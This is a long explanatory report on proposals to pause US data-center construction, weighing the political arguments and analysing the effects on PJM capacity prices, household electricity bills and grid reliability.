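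Supporters of a pause answer that the public can't win that kind of control without something to bargain with. In Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, the organizer Astra Taylor likes the idea of democratic governance but says "you need to have leverage". Someone without millions of dollars for lobbying can still turn up at a zoning meeting. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) also describes a moratorium as a source of leverage rather than the goal.

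Based on the Carnegie figures, a developer facing a year's delay should be willing to accept conditions costing up to roughly $550 million to avoid it. If the developer could open in another state only three months late, at similar cost, it should pay no more than about $178 million. A single town therefore has some bargaining power, though much less than the value of the project suggests.

A national halt would have far more leverage. Under the Sanders bill, the ban would end only when Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment, so companies that now lobby against such laws would have a reason to lobby for them. But they would also have a reason to lobby for repealing the ban. Phillips-Robins and colleagues instead recommend faster approval for projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy or paying for grid upgrades, and they advise critics to "strike better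 bargains" with developers rather than block them.

### Opponents who fear advanced AI

The remaining critics share the second motive for a pause. Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks Sanders's concern about AI is sincere but the bill is a roundabout way to act on it. As Purser describes it in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, the government would regulate buildings to limit compute, and limit compute to hold back what AI can do. Either step could fail. AI made up only about a quarter of data center work in 2025, and the bill would also cover some of the other work. Purser would rather have Congress protect whistleblowers, use chip export controls only for safety, and fund a safety institute with the power to evaluate leading models.

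In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that people who fear a catastrophe should oppose the bill even if they would make large sacrifices to slow AI. Leicht's first reason is that AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected. Progress depends on huge, visible data centers, several companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. A halt could upset all three conditions, and the industry that emerged afterward might be harder to govern.

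The second reason is political. A pause could pass only with votes from people worried about jobs, household bills, the environment and big technology companies, who far outnumber those trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. Leicht expects that in negotiations this coalition would first give up the provisions that matter most for safety. Politicians in a hurry before an election would keep the construction ban and put off the international treaty that would stop the same work from resuming abroad. Leicht thinks this would leave the world less safe than no law at all, even though a partial victory is still progress in most areas of policy.

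Some evidence supports that prediction. By June the House sponsors' summary no longer had the phrase about humanity's future. But the proposal still included the chip export restrictions, which Leicht expected to be among the first provisions cut.

Another worry is that the moratorium would tie AI safety to environmental complaints about data centers. Food & Water Watch advised Sanders's office on the moratorium, according to Mother Jones, so voters may associate it with water and electricity rather than runaway AI. Some people who fear AI think the claims about water are exaggerated. If they are right, opponents could point to the exaggeration to dismiss later safety bills. Purser adds that a campaign led by progressives could make AI safety a "left" issue just when it needs Republican votes. On this argument, supporters would use up scarce political goodwill on a measure that might delay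 the most advanced AI by only a few months.

### Does a construction ban open the way to stronger limits?

Supporters reply that a bold demand changes what politicians are willing to discuss. A proposal outside the Overton window (the range of ideas considered respectable) can fail and still make a milder one look reasonable. Political scientists call this the radical flank effect.

The idea of a construction moratorium has become more respectable. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people dismissed the group's call for a national halt in October 2025, but other organizations joined within months. In February, after Denver announced its own pause, Senator Bernie Sanders said in a statement that people had seen his proposal as "radical, fringe and Luddite" but no longer did.

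A reader who replied to Purser on Asterisk pointed out that the bill, with its export controls, was "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering". Purser agreed, and accepted that the bill would slow AI at least slightly if it could pass. Another reader saw it as a way to introduce the risks of AI to people who became interested in the subject because of their electricity bills and might not otherwise listen.

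Leicht answers that the radical flank effect depends on moderates who want a milder version of the same proposal, and that none had appeared. Democratic moderates such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman had attacked the idea within hours. That argument is weaker now than in the spring. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has since called for a national moratorium, and Nancy Mace, a Republican congresswoman from South Carolina, has supported one in her state, according to Brookings.

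Still, support for stopping data centers isn't the same as support for limiting AI. The clearest sign that one leads to the other is the September bill to ban superintelligence, but Sanders was behind both that bill and the moratorium. The AI company employees who petitioned for a way to slow development had their own reasons. The timing is therefore consistent with the supporters' theory but doesn't confirm it. There is as little evidence for the backlash critics predict, since no safety bill has yet clearly failed because lawmakers associated it with the moratorium.

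### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk is worth taking for faster medical research, or whether a town should have the right to refuse a project that benefits the rest of the country. Much of it, however, depends on questions of fact:

- How much do new data centers add to household bills and to the risk of blackouts, and can special electricity terms for large customers prevent it?
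- Where do data centers seriously strain water supplies, and would different cooling or a different site solve the problem?
- Do host communities gain more in jobs and taxes than they lose through noise, pollution and tax breaks?
- When a government blocks a project, does the developer give up, wait or build somewhere else?
- How much would a shortage of new data centers slow the most advanced AI, given that companies can also improve their methods and use their existing chips better?
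- Would governments and researchers use the extra time to make AI safer?
- Do officials write better rules during a pause than they would have written while construction continued?

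## Would a pause keep electricity bills down?

Data centers have raised some Americans' electricity bills, most clearly in the mid-Atlantic states, where they have pushed up the price of keeping power plants available. Most of that cost comes from data centers that did not exist when the region's grid operator set the price, so a pause could in principle prevent some of it. But a short pause would probably save households there very little before 2030, because the grid operator has already set this price through May 2029. A cap also keeps the price so far below what it would otherwise be that demand could fall a lot before the price dropped.

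### The three parts of a bill

A household's electricity bill pays for energy, capacity and wires, and a new data center can affect all three.

Energy is the electricity itself. In regions with a wholesale market, the grid operator runs the cheapest power plants first, and the most expensive plant it needs at any moment sets the price for all of them. A data center draws power day and night, so the operator has to run expensive plants more often.

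Capacity is a payment to power plants for being available when demand peaks, whether or not they run. Wires are the transmission lines, substations and local networks that carry the power. Utilities recover the cost of wires from customers over decades, and regulators decide how much of the cost of a data center's new substation other customers pay through their rates.

The best evidence comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 mid-Atlantic and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. Its territory includes northern Virginia's cluster of data centers. Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54 percent in a year, according to Utility Dive (2026). Energy made up 60 percent of the total, transmission 22 percent and capacity about 16 percent. Capacity costs rose fastest, by 262 percent, but energy costs rose more in dollars, by roughly $14 billion compared with $8 billion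 for capacity. Energy prices also depend heavily on the price of natural gas, so data centers caused only part of the increase in energy costs.

### How PJM sets the price of capacity

PJM buys capacity in an auction, normally about three years before it needs the power. The auction works as follows:

1. PJM forecasts peak demand for a "delivery year" that runs from June to May. Utilities report how much new demand they expect from large customers, including data centers that nobody has built yet.
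2. PJM adds a reserve margin, 20 percent in the latest auction, to cover breakdowns and extreme weather. It then discounts each plant's capacity for the times the plant may fail.
3. Owners of power plants offer their capacity at a price. Customers who promise to cut their use at peak times can make offers too.
4. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, until supply meets a demand curve that sets how much it will pay for each additional megawatt. The curve allows a higher price when capacity is scarce.
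5. Every accepted seller in an area receives the same price, in dollars per megawatt per day.
6. PJM charges the utilities and other companies that supply customers, and they pass the cost on.

Because all sellers receive the same price, a small increase in demand can raise total costs a lot. In July 2026, PJM bought about 138,000 MW of capacity for the year starting in June 2028, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). At that volume, each $1 increase in the daily price per megawatt adds about $50 million a year.

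Prices have risen much more than that. The auction for 2024/25 closed at $28.92 per MW-day and the next one at $269.92. Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro then sued PJM over rising costs, and the settlement capped the price in later auctions. The July 2026 auction closed at its $325 cap and still left PJM 6,831 MW short of its target. Without the cap, the price would have been $554.72, according to Techstrong IT.

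### How much of the cost comes from data centers

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, has estimated how much of the cost of each auction since prices jumped is due to data centers. It removes their demand from the forecast, calculates what the auction would have cost, and compares that with the actual cost.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total cost | Cost attributed to data centers | Share |
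|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

The estimate for 2025/26 comes from S&P Global (2026), and the figure for 2026/27 comes from subtracting the other two years' figures from the monitor's total for the first three auctions. Over all four auctions, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in capacity costs (46 percent) to data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026).

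The cap has held down the actual price since 2026/27. It saved customers $3.2 billion in that first year alone, according to Utility Dive. The cap narrows the gap between the actual cost and the cost without data centers, so the falling share does not mean that data centers matter less.

The monitor's comparison removes every data center, including those already running, while most pauses would stop only new ones. This makes little difference, because about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 came from data centers not yet built when PJM held the auction, as Utility Dive reported. The $6.2 billion works out to about $93 for the year for each of PJM's 67 million residents, including what they pay indirectly through businesses.

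A second limitation is that the comparison changes only demand. Without data centers, owners might have closed more old plants, which would have raised the price again. According to RTO Insider, the monitor accepts that supply would eventually have tightened anyway, but more slowly, leaving the market more time to respond.

Suppose a home uses 3 kW, or 0.003 MW, when demand on the grid peaks. At the 2024/25 price, its capacity cost for a 30-day month was 0.003 × $28.92 × 30, or $2.60. At the 2028/29 price, it will be 0.003 × $325 × 30, or $29.25. Without the price cap, it would have been $49.92.

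Data centers account for at most about $11 of the $29.25, based on the monitor's 38 percent figure. The true amount is probably lower, because the 38 percent includes extra capacity that PJM bought for the data centers, which pay for some of it themselves. More than half of the $26.65 increase since 2024/25 would therefore remain without the data centers. Actual bills also vary, because PJM's charges include a share of the reserve margin, and some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts that shield their customers from the auction price.

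### Why other studies find smaller effects

More demand can also lower rates. Many of a utility's costs, such as those of its existing lines, stay the same however much electricity it sells, so a large new customer can share them with existing customers.

Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), so its average rate is 10 cents per kWh. A data center then buys another 2 billion kWh a year. If serving it costs $100 million a year, the average rate falls to 9.2 cents. If serving it costs $300 million, the rate rises to 10.8 cents. The break-even point is $200 million, or 10 cents for each new kWh. The average rate falls whenever new demand costs less per kWh to serve than the current average rate.

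A 2025 comparison of states by researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that retail electricity prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where electricity use grew faster. That is good evidence that growth does not always raise rates, but it doesn't show that data centers lowered household bills. Cheap electricity attracts data centers, so low prices may have caused some of the growth. Large customers also usually pay lower rates than households, so a state's average price can fall just because they buy a larger share of the power. In addition, the study period ended before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025.

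A national estimate falls between these results. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found operating data centers raised US wholesale electricity prices by 2 to 6 percent on average between 2021 and 2025, and by more near large clusters. If wholesale power makes up half of a $150 monthly bill, this adds roughly $1.50 to $4.50. The estimate excludes planned data centers, which account for most of the cost attributed to data centers in PJM's capacity auctions.

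These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim in Food & Water Watch's 2025 letter that data centers largely caused the rise in electricity rates between 2021 and 2024. Song and colleagues attribute the increases from 2022 to 2024 mainly to natural gas, which became much more expensive after Russia invaded Ukraine. They think data centers contributed to later increases.

Even within PJM, the answer depends on which costs one counts. Howland (2026) reports in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* that wholesale costs rose 46 percent to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 that the monitor had reviewed by August, and that data centers accounted for 9 percent of the total. That figure is compatible with data centers' 46 percent share of capacity charges over four auctions, because capacity is only one part of wholesale costs and the auctions also cover years that have not begun.

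Some analysts at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on AI infrastructure, blame PJM more than the data centers. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) rebuilds the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and estimates that errors in the model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, or about $180 per person. This estimate doesn't contradict the monitor's. If PJM overestimated how much capacity it needed while data centers were adding demand, correcting either problem would have lowered the price. The savings would overlap, so the two estimates shouldn't be added together.

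### How much demand a pause would have to remove

A pause that removed half of the planned data centers might not produce half of the possible saving. While the price is at the cap, a fall in demand first reduces the shortage without lowering the price. Households save only when demand falls far enough to bring the price below the cap.

Maryland's consumer advocate wanted PJM to use a lower demand forecast in its next auction. PJM's chief executive, David Mills (2026), told the advocate that this would not affect bills, because he estimated that demand would have to fall substantially before the price dropped below the cap.

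The shortage gives a rough idea of how far the demand forecast would have to fall for the price to drop below the cap. PJM's latest target required about 0.94 MW of discounted capacity for each megawatt of forecast peak demand, so eliminating the 6,831 MW shortage would take a reduction of nearly 7,300 MW in the forecast. The price might drop below the cap with a somewhat smaller or larger reduction, depending on the demand curve and the sellers' offers. A pause in one county would be far too small to matter, unless that county were one of the few with several gigawatts of planned data centers.

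New York, Texas and Oregon are outside PJM, so their pauses do not directly affect its auctions. A pause by one PJM state would spread any saving over the whole region, and the saving would disappear if the projects moved to another PJM state.

However, forecasts are already falling without a regional pause. The utility company Exelon cut its count of "high probability" projects from 18 GW to 11 GW between the end of 2025 and July 2026, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026). The office, which represents the state's utility customers, expected local resistance to data centers to reduce the next forecast too. PJM had planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW to fill the shortage. According to Howland's *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026), utilities had lowered their forecasts so much by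 November that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need only 630 MW.

If the shortage is really that small, the price is closer to falling below the cap than Mills suggested, and a pause could save more. But PJM has to use the new forecast first. Its next auction is planned for December 9, 2026, and covers the year starting in June 2029. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that the market monitor and state consumer advocates asked for a delay until PJM had cut data centers from the forecast. PJM refused, and advocates from five states then appealed to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets. They warned that FERC might be unable to undo the results, according to *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (Focal News, 2026). PJM's board replied that a late change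 would disrupt the market and that removing data centers from the forecast could leave the region with too little capacity. If the auction goes ahead as planned, a pause that begins in 2027 will come too late to affect most capacity charges before June 2030.

### Who pays if the data centers never arrive

PJM's customers pay for the capacity it buys even if the expected demand does not appear. In an ordinary auction, they risk paying for a year of capacity they don't need. The special purchase would be much riskier because it could commit them for 15 years. Maryland's consumer advocate told Inside Climate News, in *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*, that the state's customers would have to pay for those commitments if the projected data centers were not built.

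At the current capped price of $325 per MW-day, 6,800 MW for 15 years would cost about $12.1 billion (6,800 × $325 × 365 × 15), and 630 MW would cost about $1.1 billion. Customers may therefore have avoided a commitment of more than $10 billion because of the lower forecast. The actual contracts could cost more than these estimates, because new power plants may need a higher price.

Stranded costs are what customers must still pay for power plants and grid equipment that are no longer needed. A pause can prevent these costs if it begins before a utility builds, but it can create them if it begins afterward, because a new substation may have no data center to serve and other customers may have to pay for it. The effect on bills therefore depends partly on whether the pause exempts projects on which a utility has already spent money.

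Debt adds to the risk. In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was increasing risks to the global financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank was concerned with financial stability rather than electricity bills, but if a data center developer promised to pay a utility for 15 years and went bankrupt in the third, the utility would probably lose most of the remaining payments.

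A pause could make bankruptcies more likely. Morningstar DBRS, a credit rating agency, thinks moratoriums and other restrictions could weaken the credit of data center projects by making their future less certain, according to Utility Dive. Before they start building, utilities can protect other customers by requiring collateral, such as cash or a bank guarantee. The collateral protects those customers whether a project fails because of debt, weak demand for AI or a moratorium.

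### Could data centers pay their own way?

Many utilities now use large-load tariffs, which are special terms for very large customers. A typical tariff requires a data center to sign a long contract, provide collateral, and pay for most of the power it reserves even if it uses less. In Ohio, the utility AEP charges new data centers for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. A developer that reserved 500 MW and used only 100 MW would still pay for 425 MW.

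These terms protect well against stranded local equipment. They also discourage speculative requests, which lowers the demand forecast without stopping real projects. How much they protect households depends on the details. Of nine grid operators that Song and colleagues compared, four charged new customers part of the cost of strengthening the grid for them, two (including PJM) were planning or discussing it, and three did not. Britain's rule requires a customer to pay any cost above £1,720 per kilovolt-ampere (kVA), a unit of connection size. If a 50,000 kVA connection required £100 million of work on the local network, the customer would pay £14 million and other customers would pay the remaining £86 million.

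PJM's transmission charges have a similar problem. In June 2026, FERC told PJM to justify its rules for large customers, but consumer advocates want a stronger order. They say the existing rules guarantee that households will pay some of the transmission costs data centers cause (Maryland Office of People's Counsel, *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order*, 2026).

A local tariff also cannot undo a rise in the regional price, so a data center can pay for everything it uses and still make electricity more expensive for other customers. A 1,000 MW data center that pays $325 per MW-day for capacity spends about $119 million a year. If its demand raised the auction price by $5 per MW-day, other customers would pay about $250 million more a year.

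Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies made the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on March 4, 2026. The pledge is meant to protect Americans from "increased utility bills as a result of the development of these data centers", in words quoted by the American Public Power Association. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, thinks the companies cannot keep this promise under PJM's current rules, because data centers and households buy capacity in the same auction.

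Under Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed backstop auction design V3* (2026), data centers would preferably bring their own new power plants. PJM would hold a separate auction for those that did not, and they would sign 15-year contracts for the capacity they needed. Data centers would pay for their own demand and bear the risk that it never appeared. According to the American Public Power Association, Monitoring Analytics has said that such a requirement would limit or remove the effect of uncertain forecasts on other customers, but that the effect of existing data centers would remain.

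PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) proposes a less complete separation. From the 2029/30 delivery year, PJM would exclude demand from new large customers without their own new supply when it sets the amount of capacity to buy at auction. This would have much of the effect that a pause could have on capacity prices, without stopping construction. However, PJM (2026) told state legislators that the exclusion would apply only to demand above the forecast for the 2028/29 auction. Households would keep paying for the effect of data centers already in that forecast, including unbuilt ones.

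PJM's plan for the special purchase gives less assurance about who would pay. According to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, consumer advocates protested that the plan would send costs to areas where ordinary customers might have to cover them, contrary to the companies' pledge. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reported that FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about how PJM would divide the costs, and that PJM postponed the purchase.

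A pause could therefore go further than these rules by removing unbuilt projects from the forecast and holding down energy prices. Under the rules, data centers outside the capacity auction would still raise the price of electricity unless they brought enough new supply to match their use. But a pause would also block projects that could lower rates by sharing a utility's fixed costs, while a well-designed tariff would let those projects go ahead.

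### How long a saving would last

A pause on permits takes time to affect demand. Data centers take 18 to 36 months to build, so a one-year pause starting in January 2027 would mostly delay demand that would otherwise have arrived between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. Capacity prices could react sooner because they depend on forecasts, but only in auctions that PJM has not yet held. A freeze on grid connections, like the one in Texas, affects demand almost immediately.

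The shortage after a pause depends on whether developers resume at their old pace or build faster to catch up. Suppose a region is 7 GW short of capacity, and demand grows by 3 GW a year and supply by 1 GW. The table shows the shortage in gigawatts, counting from the year when a one-year pause stops demand growth.

| | No pause | Pause, then the old pace | Pause, then a catch-up year |
|---|---|---|---|
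| Start | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| After 1 year | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| After 2 years | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| After 3 years | 13 | 10 | 13 |

If developers resume building at the old pace, the shortage stays 3 GW smaller than it would have been. If they catch up, the benefit disappears within a year of the pause ending. Developers can keep designing sites and ordering equipment during a pause, so they will probably catch up at least partly. Either way, households would save nothing on capacity while the price stayed at the cap.

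The saving would last longer if new power plants opened during the pause, but supply has responded slowly so far. The July 2026 auction attracted only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades, down from 774 MW in the previous auction, even though PJM's capacity target had risen by about 3,600 MW. PJM acknowledges that a price cap can discourage investment. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) also attributes the slow response to uncertainty about how many data centers will come and about PJM's future rules. A pause could add to that uncertainty if it had no clear end, though a fixed end date might make it easier for investors to plan.

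New generation seems to appear about three years after a county gets its first data center, according to national data in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026). The estimate for the third year is too imprecise to rule out no effect, and the relationship was negative in the Northeast. But if new plants follow data centers, a pause could delay some of the supply along with the demand. A one-year pause would then bring the region little closer to having enough power, and longer-lasting savings would have to come from changing who pays.

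## Would a pause protect the power supply?

New data centers can push demand above what power plants can supply on the hottest or coldest days. A pause would reduce the risk of such a shortage, mainly around 2029 and 2030, but power plants and transmission lines take too long to build for supply to catch up in a year. Existing data centers can also destabilize the grid by disconnecting all at once, and a pause would do little to prevent that.

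Local lines account for 80 percent of power cuts, according to NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026), so neither problem explains most of them. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets and enforces reliability standards for the larger system of power plants and transmission lines.

### How close the grid is to a shortage

NERC compared expected supply and demand over the next ten years and found that 13 of 23 regions may struggle to meet demand. It expects summer peak demand to rise by 224 GW, mostly because of new data centers. Its forecast was 132 GW a year earlier and 55 GW in 2022, according to slides from NERC.

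Utility Dive reported that the regions at high risk include PJM, Texas, much of the Midwest and parts of the Pacific Northwest. High risk means planned supply would miss a region's reliability target or a similar benchmark. The traditional target allows a shortage on one day in ten years. In a shortage, operators usually cut power to one area after another to prevent a wider blackout.

NERC expects PJM's reserve margin to fall below its target from 2029. A study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator included a worst case with shortages on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times what PJM's standard allows (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*).

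NERC found that the outlook for Texas had improved for 2026 and 2027, but it expects demand to outpace new supply after that. Grid Strategies' *A Preliminary Review of Seasonal Capacity Supply* lists Texas only under shortages during extreme events, but it lists PJM under ordinary seasonal shortages as well.

The grid has coped so far. PJM expected demand to peak at about 156,400 MW in summer 2026 and had a 26 percent reserve, above the standard of 18.6 percent, according to the Pennsylvania radio station WDAD. During a heat wave on July 2, demand would have reached a record 168,158 MW without the cuts that customers made to help the grid. That was 7.5 percent above the expected peak but below PJM's extreme-weather forecast of 169,126 MW, according to ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies. Baker (2026) told PJM's members in *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July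 2-3* that PJM met the demand even though more power plants than usual were out of service. PJM also obtained federal emergency orders covering emissions and backup generation.

The previous record, set in 2006, was only about 2,600 MW lower. Expected growth in demand is therefore a bigger problem for PJM than current demand.

The outlook for the winter of 2026–27 is mixed. NERC thinks supplies have improved but expects demand to rise in 21 of 23 regions (Skinner, *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*). FERC, the federal energy regulator, found more generation than a year earlier but a smaller margin for error because of data centers (The Times Leader, *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold*, 2026). Transmission lines and gas pipelines are among the weak points (Walton, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource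 improvements*, 2026). Lower demand from a pause would make a fuel shortage easier to manage, although a pause would not add pipelines.

### Why forecasts run high

Developers often apply for power in several places and build where they can get it first. If a company wants one 500 MW data center and applies to three utilities, each utility receives a genuine request for 500 MW, but their forecasts together include 1,500 MW. The total would be right if each utility counted a third of the request, but a utility may not know about the other two applications.

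The rules for joining the queue have made this worse. Under "first come, first served", developers rushed to apply to secure their place, according to Song and colleagues. Operators in several regions, including Frankfurt and Virginia, now give priority to projects that are ready to build. Texas also checks for multiple applications, while PJM was still planning or discussing such checks when Song and colleagues compared the two.

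NERC's 224 GW figure relies on forecasts that leave out speculative projects and count a data center only after its developer has made commitments, so it is not a simple total of requests. The projects they count can still run late or fail. PJM and Texas have revised their forecasts since NERC collected its data. NERC says the new versions show some near-term projects slowing or disappearing, while requests for later years keep rising.

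NERC may also have underestimated supply. Its risk ratings leave out most of the power plants that PJM and two neighboring grid operators agreed to fast-track in 2025. NERC thinks the fast-tracked plants in the Midwest would eliminate that region's shortfall in reserves if they opened on time. PJM's expected shortage could shrink for the same reason.

### Could supply catch up during a pause?

PJM already serves about 10 GW of large data centers and similar sites, and it forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030 (PJM, 2026). If the new demand arrived evenly over four years, a one-year pause would delay about 7.5 GW, slightly more than the shortage in PJM's July 2026 capacity auction. A permit pause in 2027 would also be well timed, because it would mostly delay demand that would otherwise arrive around the time NERC expects PJM's reserves to fall below target.

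A pause would help by delaying demand, but supply might grow very little in the meantime. Between 2024 and 2025, the grid that NERC oversees lost 21 GW of fossil-fueled capacity and gained 23 GW of peak capacity from batteries, wind and solar. The net gain was about 2 GW, while NERC's forecast implies that peak demand will grow by an average of 22 GW a year. If supply kept growing that slowly, a year without any growth in demand would let it catch up by only about 2 GW.

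Construction could speed up, but the equipment is scarce. Average waits for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to Song and colleagues. The table compares typical waits with the length of a one-year pause. The turbine and transformer figures are approximate and are for orders placed around 2025.

| What the grid needs | Typical wait | Share of the wait covered by a one-year pause |
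|---|---|---|
| Large transformer | Up to 4 years | At least a quarter |
| Large gas turbine | About 4 to 7 years | A seventh to a quarter |
| New transmission line | 5 to 10 years | A tenth to a fifth |

A pause would therefore help mainly by giving projects already under way time to finish. At least 390 of the nearly 900 transmission projects that NERC counted had missed their original dates.

Suppliers would probably keep investing through a short pause, because a power plant earns money for decades. A longer pause could also lead owners to close some existing plants. Owners have kept old plants open partly because demand is rising, and the capacity they plan to retire over ten years has fallen by about 10 GW, to 105 GW. If a pause held back 7.5 GW of demand but led owners to close 3 GW of plants they would otherwise have kept, the grid would be only 4.5 GW better off.

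The effect on new power plants is harder to predict. In one of Ma's estimates, a 2.7-fold increase in a county's data center floor area was associated with only about 3 MW of additional new generating capacity there. That suggests a pause would prevent little new capacity from being built, but the estimate probably leaves out much of the capacity built in response to data centers, because they also draw power from plants in other counties.

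NERC's six priority recommendations include faster approval of power plants and transmission lines, more care over retiring plants, and data centers that can reduce their demand when the grid is under stress. None of the six is to stop building data centers.

### Cutting demand for a few hours instead

Grid operators build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so most of the time they have capacity to spare. A flexible data center would use that spare capacity and cut its demand when power ran short. It could slow its computing, switch to batteries or run its own generators.

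Song and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Duke University researchers that the US grid could take 76 GW of new demand in this way. That is about 10 percent of the country's peak demand, and about a third of the growth that NERC expects in its larger territory over ten years. The researchers added a constant new load to hourly records of past demand in each of 22 grid areas, then calculated how much that load would have to be cut to keep total demand below past peaks. They increased the load until the cuts reached 0.25 percent of the electricity it would use at full power all year. With cuts of 1 percent, they found room for 126 GW.

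Suppose a grid has a peak demand of 100 GW and adds 10 GW of data centers. The data centers have to cut back only when other demand exceeds 90 GW. If they cut back by an average of 2.19 GW for 100 hours a year, they give up 219 gigawatt-hours. That is 0.25 percent of the 87,600 gigawatt-hours they would otherwise use. Even during those 100 hours, they run at 78 percent of full power on average.

Cuts on this scale would cost a developer much less than a pause. In the Carnegie Endowment's model of a 100 MW data center, losing 0.25 percent of the computing would initially cost about $6 million a year in revenue, compared with about $550 million for opening a year late. Flexibility would cost more if the owner had to buy extra batteries or if a brief cut interrupted a long calculation.

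The 76 GW estimate is closer to an upper limit than to a plan. It leaves out bottlenecks within each grid area. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a region with surplus power may have little secure capacity where a developer wants to build. Past peaks are also an imperfect guide to what power plants can supply at other times. In Saskatchewan, for example, NERC sees a risk of shortages in spring and fall, when more plants are closed for maintenance.

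According to Mughees and colleagues, operators can anticipate many of the changes in power use during AI training, but they generally can't delay answering a user without making the service worse. Sites that mainly serve users might therefore have to get much of their flexibility from batteries and generators.

Early trials are promising but small. In Phoenix in 2025, the company Emerald AI used software to cut the power use of 256 AI chips by 25 percent for three hours. Meta used 16,000 chips to train one of its Llama models, so the trial does not show that a huge campus could reliably make the same cut. Customers of all kinds have together made much larger cuts. On July 2, these cuts kept PJM's peak load about 5,400 MW below the record it would otherwise have reached, judging by Baker's preliminary figures.

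Flexibility protects other customers only if the grid operator can count on it. Texas lawmakers have given ERCOT, the state's grid operator, more authority to cut off new large customers to prevent an emergency. Elsewhere, operators can ask the Department of Energy for authority to order data centers onto backup generators as a last resort, according to Skinner. A binding agreement signed before a data center connects would be more dependable than an emergency order, and it would address shortages at peak demand without delaying construction.

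### When the wires are full

A region can have enough power plants but too little grid capacity to deliver their electricity. In July 2022, the Greater London Authority, London's regional government, warned that large housing projects in three west London boroughs might have to wait until 2035 for electricity. Data centers had clustered there, close to major fiber-optic cables, and reserved much of the remaining grid capacity. Electricity network companies later made capacity available to smaller projects and let some developers take their power in stages.

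An early pause on data centers could have kept grid capacity free for homes. A pause in 2022 could still have stopped data centers from reserving more capacity, but it would have been too late to release what they had already reserved. Long waits for a grid connection are now common. Song and colleagues report that a new data center takes about seven years from planning to connection in London and Virginia, and two and a half years in Dallas.

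Since January 2026, the Netherlands has taken a narrower approach than a pause by giving priority to grid connections with a social purpose, such as those for homes, hospitals, schools and national defense. A similar rule in west London could have put housing first without blocking data centers in places with spare capacity. However, such a rule doesn't add capacity, so where the grid is already full, it only changes the order in which projects are connected.

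### When data centers disconnect all at once

Switching a data center to backup power can relieve the grid in a shortage. When many data centers switch without warning, they can destabilize it. On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data center demand disappeared from the grid in Northern Virginia. NERC's *Incident Review* reconstructs what happened:

1. At about 7 p.m., a device that protects against lightning failed on a high-voltage transmission line and caused a short circuit.
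2. Automatic equipment shut off the line, then tried to reconnect it three times from each end. The fault was permanent, so the area had six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second and cut local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.
3. Backup systems switched the data centers' computers to batteries. Many such systems return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers.
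4. Some data centers also counted the dips. Their controls typically moved a site to backup power after three dips in a minute and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW left the grid at once.
5. Power plants were now producing more than customers were using. Voltage rose as high as 7 percent above normal, and operators switched off equipment that was raising it. The grid's frequency settled in about four minutes, but the 1,260 MW stayed off for hours.

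Each data center had disconnected itself to protect its computers; no utility had cut it off. Their combined reaction was larger than the grid operators had anticipated. The voltage never reached a dangerous level, but NERC warned that the risk would grow with the number of data centers.

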